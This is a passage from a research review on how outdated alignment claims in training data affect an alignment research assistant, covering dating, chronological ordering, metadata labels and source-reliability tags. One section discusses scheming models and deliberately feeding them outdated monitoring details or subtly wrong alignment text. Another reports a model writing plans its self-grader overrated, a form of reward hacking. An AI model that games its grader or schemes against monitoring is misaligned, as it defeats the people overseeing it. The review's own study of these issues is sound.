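Both positions have consequences for outdated claims, though neither side was arguing about them. Under Millidge's plan, all the assistant's specialist knowledge would come from one fairly small collection added late in training. People could review this collection, date it, attach corrections and replace it when the field moves on, which would be impractical for the whole web. But the collection would have to be current, which StampyAI's public dataset is not.

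The filter would also miss some writing about alignment, and what it misses might be outdated. Newspapers and general blogs repeat the field's best-known claims, while corrections tend to stay on the specialist sites that the filter removes. The base model might be trained on news stories about *AI 2027* but not on its authors' later forecasts.

Keeping the literature in the training data avoids that imbalance. The model is trained on the refutations along with the errors, provided the developer's software hasn't already removed the comments, but it still has to distinguish between them.

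The two aims conflict most over inaccurate text. For someone worried about deception, an old description of monitoring methods is safer than a current one, because it would mislead a scheming model about what its developers can see. As a fallback, Millidge suggests having language models write "plausible but subtly wrong" alignment material and training on that. The experiments with planted facts suggest this could work rather well. But it would be a very bad way to train a model that will later help with alignment research, and fine-tuning the model afterwards on the real literature may not remove every planted error. Methods exist for removing single claims from a trained model, but they have their own problems.

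### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train the same assistant twice on the same alignment writing, with superseded claims marked in only one of the runs, and then score both versions' answers to research questions. None of the published work covered here does this. Searches of arXiv also found no such experiment, though someone may have run one privately or described it in other terms.

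The experiment closest to training an alignment research assistant is in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to read a proposal for an alignment project and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They had about 360 proposals from two research training programmes and set 60 aside for testing. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model standing in for a human expert, criticised and scored the plans.

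Training directly on those scores raised them by 18 points but required a huge number of expert gradings, so Ye and Benton wanted to use fewer. When Haiku graded its own plans, it achieved 39% of that improvement before it began to write plans that the grader scored highly but the expert did not. When they repeatedly fine-tuned the grader on Opus's written criticism, Haiku achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert gradings.

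The study trained Haiku on a real research task, but the score reflects only Opus 4.5's judgment of the plan. If Opus treats an outdated result as current, a plan that builds on it may score well, and the training will then teach Haiku to write more plans like it. The study didn't vary the dates or status of anything the models read, so it can't show how often that happens.

Slocum and colleagues varied how trustworthy their documents looked by attributing the false statements to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. This made no real difference to what the model came to believe, which gives some reason to doubt that a model will discount a claim because of who made it. The experiment didn't test supersession marks, though, because no claim in the documents was marked as withdrawn. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) uses materials closer to what such a test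 would need, including posts about bushfires paired with written corrections. It studies false statements in training data and the decisions that depend on them, but doesn't deal with research.

The missing experiment needn't be very expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with late addition and 13.2% with addition throughout. A small team could therefore start from an existing model. It would need a few hundred alignment claims whose corrections are known. Both versions of the training text should include the corrections, so that only the marks differ. A third version, with the same marks on the wrong documents, would show whether the model was using the content of the marks or just reacting to the extra text. The questions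 should be undated, and some should ask for a research plan.

There is already good evidence that labelling corrections helps when the model can see the labels as it answers. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models pairs of passages from EU law, one containing an error and the other the official correction. Without labels, the models picked the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage carried its date and the correction was labelled as one, the four larger models picked it 99–100% of the time. The test was easy because the prompt nearly gave away the answer. Gracia also states that it doesn't show what the same labels would do in training data, where a model reads them once, among billions of other documents, long before anyone asks the question.

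## Experiments on dates and the order of training text

Unlike the models in Gracia's test, a model trained on text with labels has to learn to use them, and it will do so only if they improve its predictions. A short calculation gives the size of that improvement for dates, and several groups have since trained models that test the calculation.

### Why the commoner version wins

In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on the token that comes next is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave that token. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if a collection contains two incompatible versions of a claim, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each version appears.

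Take an invented example. A collection has 100 passages that answer the same question about a training method. Sixty of them are older, and all 60 give answer A. Later work overturned A, and of the 40 newer passages, 30 give answer B while 10 still repeat A. That makes 70 passages for A and 30 for B. A model that can't tell old passages from new ones, and gives A the probability q, has an average loss of

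−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q).

The average loss is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits. Raising q further increases the loss. At q = 0.99 it is about 2 bits, because each of the 30 passages for B then adds 6.6 bits to the total. So the best available prediction gives the superseded answer, A, a probability of 70%, and software that always picks the most likely answer will return A every time.

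*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this link appears early in training. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on pairs of conflicting answers and found that they learned both answers without settling on either. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split theirs just as evenly.

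Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether true statements have an advantage in training because they fit together better. The models were trained from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, correct solutions had a small advantage: models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave them 54–57% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from matching the frequencies. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared and correct solutions received 49–51%, except when the rule corrupted only one step of the derivation. When the false rule was also more common, models favored it. With 60% of the solutions false, a model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false, in 90%.

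These experiments used small models and artificial problems. But a superseded claim is more like the consistent rule than like random errors, because people who repeat an old result mostly repeat the same one.

### What a date is worth

If each of the 100 passages starts with a date, the model can give A a probability of 100% after an older date, with zero loss. After a newer date, its best prediction is 75% for B, with an average loss of 0.81 bits. The average over all 100 passages falls to 0.32 bits. The date therefore reduces the average loss by 0.88 − 0.32 = 0.56 bits per passage, and this reduction pushes a model to learn to use the date.

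Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive the general form:

(lowest loss without the year) − (lowest loss with it) = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I).

I is the identity of the fact, such as a particular person's employer. V is its value, such as the name of a company, and Y is the year. H is the average uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "once we know". MI, the conditional mutual information, is how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value once we know which fact it is. In the invented example, I is always the same claim, V is A or B, Y is older or newer, and MI is 0.56 bits. If a value never changes, MI is zero and dates don't help a model predict the value.

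A date indicates what people were writing at the time, which may still be the old claim. If only 15 of the 40 newer passages give B, the date still provides 0.23 bits of information about which claim a passage gives, so the model should learn to use it. But its best prediction after a newer date is A, at 62.5%. Dates can make a correction the model's best prediction only where most of the newer text gives the correction.

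Undated questions are also a problem, because without a date the model has nothing to connect the question with the newer passages. If a random half of the training passages had no dates, 70% of that half would still support A, and the model would answer an undated question with A. That would explain how a model can have learned the newer view and still not give it.

### Ordered and shuffled biographies

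To test how dates and order affect a model, Zhao and Zhu invented 25,000 people, and more for their larger models. Each person appears in 1,000 short records spread over the years 2000 to 2024, and each record gives a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The birthday and birth city never change, the university and field change about three times, and the employer and employer's city change about ten times.

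They arranged these records into six collections. Three kept each person's records in chronological order, and the other three put all the records in random order. Within each group, one collection began every record with its year, one did so for a random half of the records, and one had no years. They then trained models of 110, 350 and 682 million parameters on each collection. For a dated question ("In 2005, …"), they accepted any value the person had held that year, and for an undated question, only the latest value.

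The model trained on shuffled, dated records did well on dated questions about every period tested, even before it had completed one pass through the collection. The model trained in chronological order could answer questions about 2005 while it was training on records from around that year, but it lost this ability as training moved on to later records. This happened in each of its five passes through the data, although every record began with the year.

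The formula explains why the years didn't help. Changing the order of the records doesn't change the collection, so over the whole of training the year provides the same amount of information in either order. But a model learns from a limited stretch of text at a time. In chronological order, consecutive records about the same person give the same employer about 99% of the time, so a model can predict the employer without the year. In shuffled order, they give the same employer only about 20% of the time. Zhao and Zhu calculate that the year added at most 0.01 bits of information per record in a chronological stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one. When they traced how the models computed their answers, they found that the model trained in chronological order read the year but gave it little weight.

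A developer who adds dates to every document and then trains in strict date order may get little benefit from the dates. Shuffling the documents makes the dates useful, but it doesn't fix the answers to undated questions. The 110-million-parameter model trained on shuffled, half-dated records gave the latest value for only 25% of undated questions. This is roughly what the frequency argument implies, since someone who has had about ten employers usually spent most of that time working for the earlier ones.

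Zhao and Zhu then trained this model a little further on records it had already seen. Some were dated records from the whole period, in random order. The rest were undated recent records, which they gave to one copy of the model in chronological order and to another in random order. The first copy answered 93% of undated questions correctly and kept its accuracy on dated questions at 98%. The second copy, trained on the same records, answered 22% of the undated questions correctly. In this experiment, accuracy on undated questions depended almost entirely on the order of the text, and the method required no label that the model had to understand.

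Order also affected how easily they could correct a model afterwards. They changed single facts by training a small add-on to the weights until the new value became likelier than the old one. The largest undated model needed a median of 49 steps after chronological training and 118 after shuffled training. Across all the sizes and date settings, chronological order saved between 27% and 58% of the steps. Their formula for the number of steps is

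N ≈ D / (η A ‖g₀‖₁).

D is how far the new value starts behind the old one, measured as a difference in log-probability. η is the size of each training step, and A is a constant fitted once. ‖g₀‖₁ is how strongly the new value's probability responds at the start to a small change in each weight, summed over all the weights. The predicted and observed numbers of steps had a correlation of 0.91. Chronological models didn't always start closer to the new value, but they moved towards it about 2.5 times as fast. Larger shuffled models took longer than smaller ones, partly because they were more confident in the old value.

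### The same comparison on web text

Real web pages are messier than invented biographies because they rarely have a date next to each statement and old pages stay online for years. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained two 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new copy of much of the web several times a year. They trained one model on the copies in random order and the other on the copies in the order the archive made them.

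They built KairosQA to test the models. It has 7,167 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. About 40% of the questions ask which team an athlete played for, and most of the rest concern awards, official positions and coaches. Each question names a year and offers four answers. The wrong answers are mostly right for a neighbouring year, so knowing roughly who is associated with a team isn't enough.

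The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy dropped steeply on questions about later years and was close to guessing for 2024, even though its training data included pages from that year. More of the same data made almost no difference, since checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from early and late in training had nearly the same accuracy for each year. The researchers think old facts outweigh newer ones because they recur in one crawl after another. An event from 2019 can appear in every crawl from 2020 to 2024, but an event from late 2024 appears in very few.

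The chronological model showed the opposite pattern. After training on text up to 2025, it correctly answered 34.1% of questions about 2018, 32.4% about 2020, 35.2% about 2022 and 38.6% about 2024. Random guessing would score about 25%. Its earlier checkpoints also did best on questions about the year just before their data ended. On general tests of language and knowledge, it scored below the shuffled model for much of training but caught up by the end.

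A score of 38.6% is still low, and it depends heavily on how famous the subject is. When the chronological model wrote its own answers about 2024, it scored around 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half, on a scale where 1 means an exact match with the correct answer's wording. Fabre and colleagues selected even the less popular subjects for being well known, and most claims in alignment research are far more obscure.

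The comparison isn't perfectly fair either. The team had trained the shuffled model before the project began, on pages from 2020 to 2024, whereas the chronological model was trained on pages from 2018 to 2025. They argue that the 2018 and 2019 pages were of lower quality and gave no advantage. The 2025 pages are a bigger worry, because many describe 2024 in hindsight. Hindsight can't fully explain the difference, though, because the shuffled model's training pages also included several years of hindsight about 2021, and its accuracy was already falling for that year.

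The experiment provides no good evidence about undated questions. The team also used an existing test, TAQA, in its standard form, which doesn't name a year in the question. All the models scored so low, between about 1.5% and 10%, that the differences between them meant little.

When a model answers an undated question badly, the main reason is probably not that it doesn't know what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the year that models implicitly treat as the present from the verb tenses they associate with different years. Across 13 models, this estimate was off from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, while the date of the Wikipedia text that each model predicted best was off by 2.71 years. For one model whose data ended in December 2023, the verb tenses implied 2023, but the best-predicted text dated from October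 2018. So a model can use the right tense for the current year and still describe the world as it was several years earlier.

### Keeping the old answers as well

An alignment research assistant needs to know the history of a claim as well as its current status, because it may have to explain why a 2023 paper made an assumption that nobody makes now. Training in strict chronological order can make a model forget that history, although the forgetting was much milder with web text than with the biographies, probably because old pages keep reappearing in later crawls.

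Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to recover what their model had forgotten. One was to average the weights of the yearly checkpoints, in the hope that the combined model would have the best knowledge from each year. These are the percentages of four-choice questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final chronological model | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
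| Equal average of all years | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| Average weighted towards recent years | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 29.6 |

Both averages were worse than the final model for every year, including the old ones. The other method replayed old text by mixing pages from 2020 equally with new pages from 2025 in the last part of training. This recovered a little of the older knowledge but reduced accuracy on 2021 to 2025, and changing the proportions only moved the loss of accuracy from one period to the other.

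Zhao and Zhu had more success with a mixed order. They shuffled the biographical records from before 2021 but kept their years, so that the model would need the years to predict them. They kept each person's records from 2021 onwards in chronological order and removed the years from half of them. This was the only arrangement they tried that produced a model accurate on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. The model also needed 16–44% fewer steps to learn a new fact than one trained on the same records fully shuffled. When they used four published editing tools to correct facts, the tools wrongly changed 50–63% fewer facts about other people in this model.

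Another experiment repeated the test with software, using version numbers in place of years. The data described 25,000 invented tools over 25 versions, with six fields such as the web address a program should call. When a question named the version, both the mixed-order and the fully shuffled model answered almost perfectly. When it didn't, the mixed-order model gave the latest value 98% of the time and the shuffled model 26%. This is the clearest demonstration that a model can learn the latest value, and which version it belongs to, but usually give a different one when the question doesn't name a version.

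The software test matters for alignment because many of the field's outdated statements are about a particular version of something, such as a model. A paper may report that the best available model fails an evaluation, and the next model may pass it. A developer could order such statements by the release date of the model they describe instead of the date of the paper.

Zhao and Zhu tested the method on a real model by training Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, on another 140 million tokens. They used 5,324 facts from KairosQA that change over time. For Tottenham Hotspur's head coach, for instance, the answer is Mauricio Pochettino for 2014–2019, José Mourinho for 2020 and Antonio Conte for 2021–2023. The training text contained undated questions and answers for 2016 to 2023 in chronological order, dated ones for 2001 to 2023 in random order, and ordinary web pages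 to preserve the model's general ability. The model's accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years. Its scores on general tests fell by about one point at most.

The model was trained on these facts in question-and-answer form, so the 98% is evidence that it can store a sequence of answers and return the last one, not that it became better at finding current answers to other questions. On KairosQA facts left out of the extra training, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously answered correctly. A shuffled version of the same training caused a similar loss, so the order wasn't the cause. For an alignment assistant, the extra training would have to cover the claims that matter, and someone would first have to list them in order.

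### Models that stop at a given year

A stricter way to control what a model knows about time is to train it only on text from before a certain year. Most of this work comes from finance, where researchers want to test whether a model could have predicted share prices from the news. An ordinary model may already have read what happened next. To avoid this, He, Lv and colleagues built a pair of models for each year from 1999 to 2024 in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch with cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a checkpoint for each year. Their 2024 checkpoint averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common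 sense and reading, compared with 69.2% for Google's similarly sized Gemma-3-4B.

The date attached to a page in a web dataset often isn't the date the page was written. Yan and colleagues point out that timestamps in the educational subset of FineWeb, a popular cleaned version of Common Crawl, record when the crawler copied each page, so a page dated 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. Kelly and colleagues, however, describe FineWeb's pages as indexed by publication date. Using the copying date is harmless for finance, because a page copied in 2015 can't contain news from 2016.

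This could ruin the method for superseded claims. If the 60 older passages in the example of 100 are still online when the crawler returns, their new copies get a newer date. The newer group then contains 100 passages, 70 for A and 30 for B, so the best prediction after a newer date is again A at 70%. The date no longer helps predict the claim for the period in which the correction appeared. Removing duplicates across crawls would help, but FineWeb removes them only within each crawl.

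Researchers could also use a series of yearly models to estimate when a claim became less common, by comparing the probability each model assigns to it. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with eight of Kelly's yearly models and 16,239 ordinary test questions. It measured how much the loss on each question and its correct answer varied between years, relative to the average loss for that question and answer. At the end of their training, other models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on the more variable questions, after adjusting for guessing, but this gap shrank to 1.4 points after controlling for several measures of difficulty.

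The correct answers to those questions never changed, so the variation reflects changes in what people put on the web. An alignment claim could likewise become less probable from one yearly model to the next because people lost interest in it, even if no one refuted it. Models of this size may also know too little about alignment for the measurement to work.

*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026), a family of models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2025, is the closest thing to a dated series for research literature. Its training text includes scientific papers, which Gebhart and Funk date by year of publication rather than by crawl. The models turn documents into vectors for searching and sorting, and can't answer questions about whether a claim still holds. Each model was also trained on everything up to its cut-off, so the 2025 model's training text includes old claims along with new ones.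 Dating by publication year can also be wrong for corrected papers, because the full text comes from a database copy made in March 2026. If an author posted a preprint in 2023 and corrected it in 2025, the corrected text could appear under 2023.

### A model's own record of when it learned something

A model may keep some trace of the order in which it learned things, even if nobody supplies dates. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. Then they examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processed new questions about the same people.

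The team averaged the activations for each of the six sets and plotted the averages along a suitable direction, where they lay on a line in the order of training. A simple classifier that read only the activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last about 90% of the time. The team also took a model that had learned two sets and fine-tuned it to report which set a person came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for people not used in the fine-tuning. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

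In principle, a model could use this signal to favour whichever of two conflicting claims it learned later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models do this without special training, and they leave conflicting statements to future work. The signal mostly reflects when the model learned about a person, and much less when it learned a particular statement. When the same people appeared in both training stages with different questions, the classifier identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this weak signal. Corrections in alignment research usually concern subjects the model has already read about, so they resemble this harder case.

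The signal can also mislead. Training the model on an old set again moved that set to the "most recent" end of the line, and training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 pushed it further in the same direction. An often-repeated superseded claim might therefore register as more recent than a correction that appeared once. Ordinary pretraining shuffles documents, so even an accurate record of their order in training would not indicate which claim is newer.

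### From employers to research claims

Changing employers is an unusually simple way for a fact to become outdated. When someone leaves Google for PepsiCo, the statement that they worked at Google in 2019 remains true. A faulty theorem, by contrast, was never true. The claim about natural latents was already false when its authors posted it, before Gillen and Harwood found the counterexample. A model that has learned to answer according to the year might output that the theorem was true in August 2025 and false in October, although only people's beliefs about it had changed.

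Each biographical record also names the person and the attribute, so the model can tell that the new employer replaces the old one. In the formula, I is known and V comes from a fixed list. Research corrections seldom make it this clear what they replace. Lorell's corrected result uses a different divergence and a different bound, and a model could easily learn it as a second theorem instead of a replacement for the first. Order or dates could help only after someone established that the two texts concern the same claim.

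In the biographies of fictional people, every record after a job change gives the new employer, so once the year is known, the only remaining uncertainty comes from people who changed jobs that year. Alignment researchers, however, continue to disagree, and some never hear of a correction, so newer writing contains both versions of a claim. This is why 0.32 bits of uncertainty remained in the invented example even with dates. The biographies also contain more repetition, with 1,000 records for each person, whereas the correction to an alignment claim may exist in one post and a few comments.

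Most importantly, a person's latest employer is by definition their current one, but the latest paper on a question may be wrong. Cammarata's essay on superposition is newer than most of the work it criticises, but it is only a working hypothesis. A model trained to give the most recent answer would present his view as the field's view until a newer essay appeared, whether or not either was right.

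The results therefore apply best to alignment claims that a particular person or group makes and updates in a clear sequence. Examples are the AI Futures Project's forecasts, where each update replaces the last, and statements of what Anthropic's interpretability team is working on. For these claims, putting recent text in chronological order late in training might well help a model give the current answer to an undated question, though nobody has tried this on alignment writing.

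Ordering the training text by date would help much less with the theorem, partly because a correction to a forum post is stored in the post itself. If a developer sorted posts by publication date, the post that relied on the faulty step, along with the note its authors added afterwards, would come before any later post that repeated the mistake. Sorting by modification date would move the corrected post to the right place, but would also move posts with trivial edits.

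## Experiments on source and quality labels in training text

A developer can label a document with its source or someone's judgment of its quality, as well as its date. A "superseded" label would work in much the same way, so experiments with web addresses, topics, quality scores and even meaningless tags give some idea of what it could do.

### Adding a web address, then removing it

In ordinary pretraining, a model gets web pages as plain text with no indication of their source, whether the page is a biography of Apple's Tim Cook or a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried a remedy that takes little compute, called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

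For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line giving its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model reads this line, but training ignores how well it predicts the line. If m is the label and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the document, the loss is

−Σ log₂ p(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

summed over the document's own tokens. For the last 10% of training the documents come without labels, so m drops out of the formula, and nothing else changes.

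The unlabelled final stage matters because people don't put a web address in front of their questions. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of only labelled text, averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense when given no labels, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. With the unlabelled final stage it reached 56.7%. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, so MeCo used a third less data. Gao and colleagues found gains at every size they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

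The score stayed at 56.7% when every address was replaced with a random string. So the labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, even when they don't identify the site. That is a little discouraging for a "superseded" mark, because pages from one site share authors, subjects and style, whereas a failed theorem and an old forecast have little in common beyond having been replaced.

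The labels still influenced the MeCo model after the final stage of training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had evidently associated some sources with better answers, or at least with text that looks more like a quiz.

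### Which labels help

Two later studies from one group compared several kinds of label, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They left the label off a random 10% of the text throughout training, rather than saving the unlabelled text for the end. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), found that only full web addresses sped up training. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without labels on 100 billion. A whole-number quality score didn't speed up training, and neither did a label giving one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats.

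This seemed to conflict with MeCo, where short topic descriptions written by a language model had worked almost as well as addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, offer a likely explanation, which is that the label has to be detailed. They tried quality scores with two digits instead of one, and topics that a language model described in its own words. They also tried putting the label after the text. There the model has to predict the label, and its errors count towards the loss. These are the average scores on nine tests:

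| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, one digit | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The gains are at most one point. Detailed labels work better than coarse ones when placed before the text, but for quality scores placed after it, coarser ones work better. The team guesses that a model trained to predict a two-digit score focuses too much on that task. When they trained classifiers on the models' activations, they found that the model trained with two-digit scores represented a document's quality slightly better and its topic worse.

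A model given both the address and the two-digit score learned faster at first but ended up performing about as well as a model given neither. Adding the one-digit score to the address lowered the average result below that of ordinary training. A developer who puts the source, date, karma and status of every forum post in one long header may therefore lose some of the benefit of each.

The MeCo result is less secure than the general finding about addresses. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran MeCo as a comparison and got 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. They give differences in data, model and testing software as possible reasons. Developers of large models have adopted labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model released that February, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. The labels it lists do not include a date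 or a review status.

A "superseded" mark has only two values, so it is coarser than anything in the table. If the pattern held, a mark placed before the text would have little effect, and one placed after it perhaps slightly more. But the nine tests cover subjects such as school science and common sense, where correcting a paper doesn't change the right answer. A mark could therefore stop the model from recommending a refuted method without changing any of these scores, or raise all of them without changing its answers about alignment.

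### Why labels can hurt

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring information from the text alone. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each label meant. A sentence in these languages starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, software replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, following one of two sets of rules. Choosing one of the two sets at each level gives 32 possible grammars.

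A label listed one, three or all five of the choices behind a sentence. Half the training sentences had the label and the other half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, with no label, and counted how often it finished the sentence grammatically:

| Choices in the label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
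| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained on text with detailed labels performed very poorly when given a short prompt. Their performance recovered with a longer prompt, and some did better than the model trained without labels.

To see why, write x for the prompt, y for the continuation and j for the label. A model that answers without a label in effect has to compute

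p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) p(j | x),

where the sum runs over all possible labels. The factor p(y | x, j) is the prediction once the label is known, and labelled training is good practice for it. The factor p(j | x) is a guess at the label from the prompt alone. A model that often gets the label for free has less reason to learn that, so its guesses are poor until the prompt is long enough to make them easy. Classifiers trained on the models' activations supported this account. After five tokens, the models with detailed labels contained almost no usable information about which grammar was in play, while the unlabelled model did.

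The average loss on unlabelled text was the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem. The effect is milder in real web text. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiments, training with web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% with five worked examples in the prompt, but only from 46.7% to 46.9% with none.

People often ask a research assistant short questions. "Does X₁ still carry the information after resampling?" doesn't indicate whether the answer should come from the August theorem or the October refutation. Another concern is that a model that has always been told which papers are out of date gets little practice at noticing this from the text, which it will need to do when a user uploads an unmarked paper.

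### Choosing between competing facts

Unlike most of these experiments, *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the model two conflicting answers and checks which one it picks. The answers differ by country rather than by date. A model asked when the school year starts will probably answer September, which is right for the United States and wrong for Australia. Its training text may well contain both answers, much as it may contain both an old claim and its correction.

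One study trained models on news articles, with or without labels giving the web address, country and continent before each article. It then asked the models 1,700 questions that don't name a country, each with one country and then another in the prompt, and checked whether the model's preference moved the right way for both. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels switched correctly on 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

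Both models were given the country at question time, so the extra 2.7 points came from labelled training. Most of the switching came from putting the country in the prompt, and most of the time neither model switched. Without a country in the prompt, the two versions of a question are identical, so no model could switch. The equivalent for a research assistant would be a developer automatically putting a "current" label in front of every question. On this evidence, training with labels would make the model respond to that label a little more often.

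### Tags that a model learns to trust

The results above concern what a model predicts when a label is present or absent. A "superseded" mark could also make the model learn less from the marked text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) first demonstrated that ordinary training can produce this effect.

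The experiment used 4,000 famous people, each with a meaningless alias. A "definition" linked an alias to a person. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, xyz is the alias and qwerty is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. The experiment used two tags and had two stages.

In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag were always true, and those with the other were always false. For example, if a true definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, answers elsewhere in the data described xyz as a queen. If a false definition identified abc as Socrates, the answers described someone else. The data never stated which tag was trustworthy, so the model could learn this only by comparing definitions with answers in separate documents.

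In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but with no questions this time. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was true. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Its loss on the two kinds of definition was essentially identical, so it had learned to reproduce both equally well but made less use of those with the unreliable tag.

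Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant". It held up over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases, and was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They also found it in three other language models and with questions about books and films. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

Three details make the result less reassuring:

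- The model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition at all, even though the false definitions never helped it.
- A tag the model had never met did better than the reliable one when the question asked directly for a name. The researchers don't know why. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag came out ahead as expected.
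- The effect weakened as they increased the number of examples in each training step, and practically vanished when each step used the whole dataset. Accuracy fell across the board too, so the cause is unclear, but pretraining uses large steps.

Part of the explanation is that, after the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's weights in a direction more similar to that of its matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, since in the standard setup a simple classifier couldn't tell from the activations which tag an alias's definition had used. If a "superseded" mark worked the same way, an assistant might rely less on an old theorem but be unable to warn anyone that the theorem had failed.

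The closest later test used much more realistic documents and got a different result. With this experiment in mind, Slocum and colleagues varied the sources of their planted falsehoods, which barely affected belief. Rewriting technical language in layman's terms weakened belief somewhat, but belief depended most on whether the documents were consistent with the false story and stated it directly. They also began every synthetic document with the same marker, to stop the model from bringing up the falsehood in unrelated answers, and the model still believed the falsehood. Nothing in their training data showed that the marker or any of the sources was unreliable, so this isn't a failed replication. It does suggest that a doubtful-looking source isn't enough to prevent belief, and that the training data has to show the source being wrong.

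### The danger of a perfect label

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model relied more on a tag when the tag was more accurate. Tags that were accurate half the time had no effect. When the tags were 95% accurate, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true definitions with the distrusted one.

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, found a more extreme effect when models could read the labels as they answered. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without notes. Telling the models to ignore the note made hardly any difference, and replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word produced just as strong an effect.

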